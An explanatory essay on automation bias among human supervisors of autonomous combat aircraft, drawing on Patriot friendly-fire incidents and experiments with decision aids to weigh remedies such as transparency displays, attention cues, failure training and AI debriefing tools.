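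TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on watch didn't know the IFF had failed. They had also practiced little with the carrier group recently, having spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. The inquiry held the captain responsible for a wrong decision, and the Navy later traced some of the IFF trouble to software used on many ships. A human decided to fire, but the decision depended partly on a machine giving no signal, as it had in the Tornado shooting. A crew that generally doubted its equipment still wouldn't have known which part was broken.

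Not every such incident is evidence of overreliance. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s on 1 March 2026. Within days, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the loss to the risks of automated weapons. But reports still disagreed about whether a Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter had fired, so nobody could yet say what role automation had played.

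### Experiments with imperfect advice

Accidents don't reveal how often people accept bad advice without disaster. Experiments can, because the researchers know when the advice is wrong.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people match friendly units with enemy targets in a simulated command post. Some aids only organised the information, while others recommended a choice. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time. Correct advice made people faster. When an aid that was right 80% of the time made a mistake, people's accuracy fell more if it had recommended a choice than if it had only organised the information. When the aids were right only 60% of the time, mistakes by either kind reduced accuracy.

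For a CCA, this suggests that a pilot shown a contact's speed, height and heading is better able to notice a mistake than one shown only a recommendation to fire. However, eighteen people is a small sample on which to base a cockpit design, and a pilot may not have time to interpret the raw information.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 35 results from 20 studies of aids that diagnose a situation, such as alarms. They estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one if it was right less than about 70% of the time. The aid's reliability affected performance more when people were busy, which implies that busy people relied on it more.

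The 70% figure is an average from mostly laboratory tasks, so it shouldn't serve as a safety standard. In 2003, nine of the Patriots' 11 engagements (82%) were correct, and the Army considered that unacceptable. The two percentages measure different things, but the comparison shows that an aid can help on average and still make intolerable mistakes.

#### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and could change their answer.

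In the full sample, people were especially likely to switch when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They counted automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves. Using a statistical model, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time when the AI's advice was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

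That is encouraging, but the experiment can't show that training was the reason. The cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the civilians. They also knew more about AI and scored better in practice, although the statistical model adjusted for both. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, but about equally often for an AI and a human, so some apparent deference to machines may be deference to advice in general.

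A larger problem in applying either study to CCAs is that half the advice conditions were inaccurate, so the AI was about as good as a coin toss. Participants also saw only ten aircraft, so they couldn't become complacent the way a pilot might after a CCA has been right 500 times in a row. The design also couldn't measure errors of omission.

### A thousand requests to fire

Suppose CCAs send 1,000 requests to fire and 10 of them are wrong. A supervisor catches 90% of the wrong requests they check properly, but may not check every request.

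wrong shots approved = wrong requests × (1 − share checked × share of errors caught)

Suppose the aircraft requests 10 wrong shots, and a supervisor who checks a request has a 90% chance of catching the error. A supervisor who checks every request approves 10 × (1 − 1 × 0.9), or 1 wrong shot. One who checks 30% of requests approves 10 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.9), or about 7. Both have formally approved every shot fired, and the record of approvals would not distinguish them.

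The result depends just as much on what the supervisor can check. In the third row of the table, the supervisor examines every request carefully but sees only the CCA's own symbol, and therefore catches 20% of the errors. The table's percentages are invented.

| Supervisor | Requests checked | Errors caught when checking | Wrong shots approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything against another sensor | 100% | 90% | 1 |
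| Checks some requests against another sensor | 30% | 90% | 7 |
| Checks everything but sees only the CCA's symbol | 100% | 20% | 8 |
| Approves without looking | 0% | none | 10 |

A supervisor who checks carefully but sees only the machine's symbol for a target does slightly worse than one who skips most checks but has an independent source of information. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little more than the symbol to go on.

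The calculation assumes that the supervisor picks requests to check at random. A good pilot would check the odd-looking ones, which helps if the mistakes look odd. But some mistakes won't look odd. The Tornado, for example, matched the stored description of a missile, so the computer showed it as one.

A better machine can lead to more wrong shots if the supervisor trusts it more and checks it less. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong requests. A supervisor who checks everything approves 1 of 10 wrong requests. If engineers halve the number of wrong requests to 5, but the supervisor then checks only a tenth of all requests, the supervisor approves 5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.6 wrong shots. This drop in checking is deliberately steep, but there is evidence that reliable automation makes people less vigilant. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found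 that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Human approval of each shot can be a valuable safeguard, but it is not sufficient. It prevents only the errors that a person has the time, information and inclination to find. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, some of the Patriot errors in 2003 occurred in semi-automatic mode, when a person approved firing on a misidentified track.

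The advocacy report *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. That is true of the sensors and much of the display, since a pilot can't add a camera in flight, but it is less true of everything else. After 2003, for example, the Army changed its training and added oversight to decisions to fire, although Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests.

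### Refusing good advice

Rejecting sound requests can also lead to deaths. Suppose supervisors wrongly refuse 3% of the sound requests they check. Checking all 990 sound requests would block about 30 good shots, while checking 30% of them would block about 9. Compared with checking 30% of requests, checking every request would prevent about 6 more wrong shots but block about 21 more good ones.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the targets, so an air force can't choose a sensible level of caution from the error rate alone. If each good shot would have stopped a fighter about to attack a crewed aircraft, the losses could outweigh the benefit. If most of the targets were radar stations that the CCA could attack two minutes later, the delay would do little harm.

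The Patriots' successes are part of the case for trusting automation. The Defense Science Board reported that they engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none of these missiles caused damage or deaths. A crew that doubted every symbol on its display might have let one through. Hawley criticizes the Patriot's automatic mode but accepts that defending against a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation, because operators who insist on controlling each step could be overwhelmed.

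The military's reaction to the second shooting was a form of underreliance too. The Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' operations, stopped letting them fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission, so the order effectively put the Patriots out of action, though luckily no more missiles came.

People also rely too little on machines in experiments. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) tested nearly 275 students on a visual detection task with help from an automated aid or another person. The students tended to rely on themselves, and they disregarded useful help more readily when it came from the machine than from a human, even though they said they preferred the machine.

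The Vincennes crew seem to have misread or overlooked correct information under extreme stress rather than decided not to trust the computer, so the case is a weaker example of distrust than it first appears.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the trials they counted, and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that rejecting good advice was much more common than accepting bad advice. Those percentages are probably too high. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 trials should have included AI advice. They counted 516, so the count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right. A cadet who kept that answer would have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

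### From consoles to cockpits

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, who made decisions on a screen with no lives at stake. The automated advice they received was also wrong far more often than an air force would accept from a CCA. The percentages therefore shouldn't be used to forecast how many bad shots fighter pilots would approve. The cause of over-reliance is more likely to carry over, because the pilot of a single-seat fighter also has to handle competing tasks, which produce complacency in the laboratory.

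Flying experience doesn't seem to protect people from relying too much on automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1998) in which experienced pilots were more susceptible to errors of omission than less experienced ones. The participants flew a simulated airliner, and some shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning that the other instruments contradicted. Like supervisors of autonomous military aircraft, airline pilots have to monitor reliable automation while busy with other tasks, though they don't usually decide whether to fire weapons.

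Differences between a fighter pilot's situation and a Patriot crew's could make the pilot either more or less prone to rely too much on the machine. Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A fighter pilot on a mission of a few hours is less likely to be bored and more likely to be overloaded. The pilot may have their own radar to check the contact, whereas the isolated battery in Kuwait had no second view of the Tornado. But the pilot may have only seconds to check it, while that crew had a minute.

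The biggest difference may be who is in danger. The crew that shot down the Tornado thought waiting could get them killed. A pilot who is prompted to approve a CCA's shot at a distant contact can often refuse and risk only missing a chance to shoot or losing an uncrewed jet. That should make it easier to say no, unless the contact appears to be heading for the pilot.

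## What keeps reliance in line with reliability?

A good remedy for overreliance makes pilots reject more of a machine's bad advice without rejecting more of its good advice. Experiments often report only whether trust rose, but higher trust is an improvement only if pilots trusted the machine too little before.

### Guiding the pilot's attention

Complacency comes largely from divided attention, so one remedy is to track where pilots look and prompt them when they neglect something important. Suppose an eye tracker shows that a pilot hasn't looked at a CCA's status for 30 seconds. The cockpit computer could flash the CCA's symbol if the aircraft has just changed course, but not interrupt the pilot if nothing has changed.

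*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* describes Kyle Smith and Thomas Schnell's test of an "attention calibration system" in real aircraft. Participants went through live combat manoeuvres while software appeared to control their aircraft, much as in the earlier Iowa experiment with nine pilots. They also did other combat-related tasks, with and without the system. With it, they performed better overall, trusted the software more and had a lower workload.

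That is a promising combination, because extra cockpit aids often add work. But the study's abstract doesn't give the number of pilots or the size of the improvements. It also doesn't explain how the system guided attention, so it's impossible to judge whether a simple reminder tone would have done as well.

The participants also sat in the aircraft they were monitoring, whereas a CCA's supervisor is not aboard. Looking at the relevant symbol doesn't help that supervisor much if the symbol is incorrect, as it was for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

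Engineers could also adapt the aircraft to the pilot's attention instead of redirecting it. *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor et al., 2025) proposes a safety barrier that adjusts the system's behaviour to the operator's measured attention. A CCA might, for example, keep further from an airspace boundary while its pilot is busy. This could make the aircraft safer but harder to predict, since the same order would produce different flight paths depending on where the pilot was looking. Pilots might also learn that they can safely ignore the aircraft.

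### Showing the machine's reasoning

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues developed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which sorts the information a machine can show its supervisor into three levels. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) explains the levels and reviews experiments based on them. For a CCA on an intercept, they might look like this:

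| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and plans | Turning north to intercept contact 4 |
| 2 | The reasons and constraints behind the plan | Contact 4 is nearest to the tanker, and there is fuel for one intercept |
| 3 | Expected results and their uncertainty | In missile range in 50 seconds, 70% likely to be hostile |

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested three levels of software transparency with people directing a mix of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended a main plan and a backup. Participants completed eight missions at each level, and the software was wrong in three of every eight. As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the software more. Their workload and response times didn't increase.

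The software in that experiment made mistakes because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. This probably made the explanations especially useful. If the display shows that the software chose a route for speed, a supervisor who knows that the commander wanted stealth can spot the mistake. An explanation gives less protection when the machine's own sensors are wrong. If a CCA mistakes an airliner for a bomber, its reasons for intercepting could be sound for a bomber and give the supervisor no sign that the identification is wrong.

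The 2018 review describes a similar experiment with a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for soldiers. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state best when the display covered all three levels, again without extra workload. Also showing the robot's uncertainty about its information brought no further benefit.

Other experiments found drawbacks. The review cites a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues in which details of sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly but slowed their decisions and increased their workload. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) reports a large increase in workload among 24 US Army aviators. They managed several computer tasks at once, with software that could take over a task when it estimated that they were overloaded. The display showed the automation's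 state and reasoning in half of the sessions. The experiment also varied control over handovers, with the aviators deciding whether to hand over a task in half of the sessions and the software forcing the change in the other half.

Showing the reasoning made the aviators worse at juggling tasks and monitoring the system, and it didn't significantly raise their trust. They understood the situation better with the plainer display. Letting them choose when to hand over a task helped more. Their reliance matched the automation better, and they spent less time needlessly checking tasks they had handed over. Vogl and colleagues recommend a plain display by default, with explanations available on demand.

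The difference from Mercado's results may come from the tasks. Mercado's participants chose between plans, so the explanation was part of the decision. The Army aviators had to read while doing several other tasks. A fighter pilot in combat is more like the aviators, but might be more like Mercado's participants when planning the next attack from a safe distance. This is an argument for changing the display during the mission, as long as the pilot makes the change and doesn't have to search for a missing explanation.

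Explanations can also encourage people to accept wrong advice. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had people supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles while software suggested new routes. In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route, and seeing the software's reasons made them less complacent. But when the software added information they found ambiguous, they became more complacent, performed worse and judged the software's reliability less accurately. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route, and the software's reasons made little difference.

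People who can't interpret an extra detail may assume the software has already accounted for it. A CCA that reports six partly conflicting radar measurements might therefore get less scrutiny than one that reports two clear ones. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* suggests that in combat, a recommendation with a short reason, a confidence level and the next action may be more useful than a full explanation. That seems sensible if the confidence level is accurate.

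### Confidence scores that mislead

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested what happens when a system's confidence scores are wrong. They put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator with a tablet for directing four CCAs against air defences. In each mission, the tablet scored up to five radar contacts on how likely they were to be real targets, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. The researchers made some of the scores misleading.

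When most of the scores were misleading, participants were significantly worse at distinguishing targets from decoys. They also followed fewer recommendations, so they had apparently noticed that something was wrong. Their trust averaged 2.4 out of 5 in those missions, compared with 3.8 in missions where the scores were mostly good. Participants could check the combined score against each CCA's own sensor data, but this didn't prevent the errors. They were also told whether they had been right, which a real pilot might not learn until after the war, if ever.

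Scielzo and Lin, who work for the simulator company CAE, concluded that the first few scores in a mission anchored trust, which then changed little when the accuracy changed. The experiment doesn't quite establish this. According to the paper's text, the mission that started well had three good scores out of five, and the one that started badly had three bad ones, so participants' trust could have reflected the majority of the scores instead of the first impression. The paper's table gives a different sequence of good and bad scores than the text does.

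A cockpit could show the system's confidence only when the pilot's trust seems wrong. Taylor describes an experiment in which Okamura and Yamada found that such prompts calibrated trust better than no prompts did. Taylor's company tried several cues for pilots monitoring dogfighting software in virtual reality. Pilots liked an indicator of whether their aircraft was on the attack or in trouble. An estimate of the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds was harder to get right, and an unreliable estimate could cause misplaced trust. Taylor adds that calibrating trust sometimes means telling the pilot to trust the system less, which a company selling the system may be reluctant to do in its own display.

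### Reading, practice and planned failures

Training doesn't compete for attention during the mission. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of introducing people to an AI teammate. Sixty people with video game experience each flew one aircraft in a two-dimensional game and commanded another, which the AI flew. Each person and the AI had to identify targets and the weapons guarding them. Twenty participants first read six pages about how the AI made decisions and what it was good at. Another 20 had a practice round with it, and 20 had neither.

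The average scores were almost identical, at 1,287 points for the readers, 1,295 for those who practised and 1,275 for the rest. But both prepared groups were quicker to give the dangerous job of approaching weapons to the uncrewed aircraft, which could survive more damage. The readers steered it by hand more often and left it in automatic mode less. Those who had practised were more willing to use automatic mode but reported more effort and frustration.

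Bowers and colleagues reasonably recommend combining the two methods, but they didn't test the combination. Seven participants gave the other aircraft so many detailed orders that they neglected their own, and some failed the round. A squadron could check a pilot for this habit before sending them out with three CCAs.

The software in the game worked as designed, so the experiment couldn't show whether either kind of preparation helps people catch a malfunction. A 2008 laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey is more relevant. People who had experienced a few automation failures during training later checked the machine's advice more thoroughly, though some complacency remained. Patriot crews in 2003 had no such preparation for the misclassifications their computer was known to make.

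Instructors could do the same with CCAs by slipping wrong identifications into simulated missions without warning. If one request in ten is wrong in training and one in a thousand is wrong in combat, pilots may learn to refuse good requests, but if the rates match, a pilot might see hundreds of requests without an error. A workable compromise is to use a high rate for practice in spotting errors, tell pilots that it is artificially high, then test them at a realistic one. The errors also need variety, or pilots will learn to recognise only the kinds the instructor uses most.

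### Asking the software why

After a mission, fighter pilots review what happened and why, often in great detail. A CCA has no pilot to question, so MIT Lincoln Laboratory is building a tool called ARCADE. It analyses the mission plan and flight data, and pilots can ask it the questions they would have asked a human pilot. The laboratory has given a prototype to the Air Force's experimental CCA unit for testing. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the project, says pilots could find the answers in the raw data themselves, but ARCADE could save a lot of time when a debriefing raises dozens of questions.

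Pilots save this time by not looking at the raw data, which creates a risk. The laboratory acknowledges that ARCADE is prone to the same problems as public language models, including bias and hallucination (fluent but false statements). It says it has made progress on these problems but gives no test results.

Pilots could overtrust an AI-written account even if it reports every event correctly. Suppose a CCA turned south just after an enemy radar switched on. ARCADE's explanation might be that the aircraft was avoiding the radar, which fits the data. But the cause could have been a software fault that misplaced the airspace boundary. The pilots would leave the debriefing with more trust in the CCA, and the fault would still be there on the next flight.

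Linking each statement to the data behind it would let pilots check the facts, but it wouldn't prove that the radar caused the CCA to turn south. Engineers could test that by replaying the flight in simulation without the radar. If the CCA still turned south, the explanation was wrong. They couldn't test every explanation this way, but they could test a random sample and tell pilots how often ARCADE's explanations failed. A debriefing leaves time for such checks, but a pilot who gets a wrong explanation in the cockpit may have to act on it within seconds.

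### The dog-handler model

Dog handlers trust their animals without being able to inspect their reasoning. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers treat opaque AI systems in a similar way, with trust coming mainly from familiarity. Handlers would take part in training the AI, see its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. They would also help investigate failures after missions and be responsible for deciding when it was safe to "take off the leash". Wood worries that explanations could give handlers a false sense of security and dull their own sense that something was wrong.

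Maj. Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), writes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that testing it changed the job from pilot to "something like a dog handler". During an early flight, the software made an inappropriate turn, and he ordered the aircraft onto a planned heading. But he argues that operators shouldn't assume every surprise is a malfunction, because an air force buys autonomy partly to get good solutions that people wouldn't have thought of.

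To test that argument with invented numbers, suppose a CCA takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are mistakes. Forty of the mistakes look odd to the pilot, and so do 190 of the 950 correct actions.

share of odd actions that are mistakes = 40 ÷ (40 + 190) = 17%

*Search* is right that most surprises would be harmless in this case. But an odd action would still be more than three times as likely to be a mistake as an average one, so a pilot who learned to ignore surprises would miss a useful warning. *Search* recommends a manual that rates tasks by how hard they are for the software, and a map of the software's reliability in different conditions. These would help pilots decide which surprises to check.

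The dog comparison has several weaknesses, some of which Wood points out. A handler can learn to see the signs that a dog is frightened and may fail, but software may fail because of a bug or bad training data with no outward sign. The same failure can occur in many networked aircraft at once. Handlers can also become too attached. Wood mentions a soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to recover a damaged robot. A pilot who hesitated to risk a favourite CCA would defeat much of the purpose of having one.

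A dog usually has one main handler, but dozens of people may deal with a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) during a single sortie. Most of them won't have helped train its software, which several companies develop separately. A handler's intuition also needs testing. An air force could ask handlers to predict where the software will fail, then compare their accuracy with that of pilots who had only read its manual.

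### When an update changes the aircraft

Wood suggests pairing handlers with a particular AI program, which engineers could move to another aircraft so that handlers keep the same partner if an aircraft is lost. But the program is the part most likely to change. Search notes that even software with ten thousand years of perfect training data would make errors if its latest update contained a bug.

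Suppose a pilot has watched a CCA fail in 5% of its intercepts, and an update doubles that to 10%. In the next 20 intercepts, the pilot should expect two failures instead of one. But the pilot might easily see none:

chance of no failures = (success rate)^(number of intercepts) = 0.9^20 = 12%

There is also a 27% chance of exactly one failure, the old version's average, so the pilot has about a 39% chance of seeing nothing worse than usual. Experience is too slow a way to detect such changes. If the update causes failures only in one rare situation, such as a low-altitude intercept over water, the pilot may not find out for years.

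Engineers can detect changes in behaviour between software versions faster by running both versions through the same thousands of simulated missions. They should report specific changes, for example that the new version turns away from a certain radar ten kilometres earlier, because a pilot can't use a description like "improved threat response". They should also give the failure rate for each kind of task, because the average can improve while performance on one dangerous task gets worse. Simulation won't reveal every difference, so pilots would still need a few supervised flights with a new version before relying on it in combat.

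Updates can also leave pilots trusting a CCA too little. A pilot whose CCA once misidentified an airliner may keep refusing its requests long after engineers have fixed the fault. In Scielzo and Lin's experiment, trust seemed to reset at the start of each mission, but those missions took place in one session, and months of experience may be harder to set aside. An air force could ask pilots to estimate a CCA's success rate before and after each update, then compare their estimates with the test results.

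### What still works without a link

Most of the displays need fresh data from the aircraft. If an enemy jams the datalink, a confidence score of 90% may stay on the screen after the situation has changed, and an attention system may direct the pilot to a symbol in the wrong place. Explanations also need more bandwidth than a bare request, and the links that resist jamming best carry the least data. The CCA's planned response to losing contact is the most useful thing to show beforehand, because the pilot can remember it.

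| Remedy | Where people have tested it | Use after the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding the pilot's attention | In flight, with simulated autonomy in the pilot's own aircraft | Little, because the display is out of date |
| Showing reasoning or confidence | Simulators and desktop tasks | Little, except for predictions already received |
| Letting the pilot choose when to hand over tasks | Desktop tasks | Only for tasks already handed over |
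| Reading about the software or practising with it | A video game | Yes |
| Training with failures | A laboratory task | Yes |
| Debriefing with ARCADE | User testing, with no published results | After landing, if the data survive |
| Involving handlers in the software's training | Proposal only | Yes |
| Reliability maps | Proposal only | Yes, if the pilot has studied them |

Only one remedy in the table has been flight-tested, and it depends on the link. The remedies that would still help a pilot under jamming have had much weaker tests or none. A simulator experiment could cheaply supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers could give one group of pilots documents, another group practice with planned failures, and a third group both. They could then cut the link mid-mission and ask each pilot where every CCA would be two minutes later, what it would be doing, and how sure they were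 of their answers.
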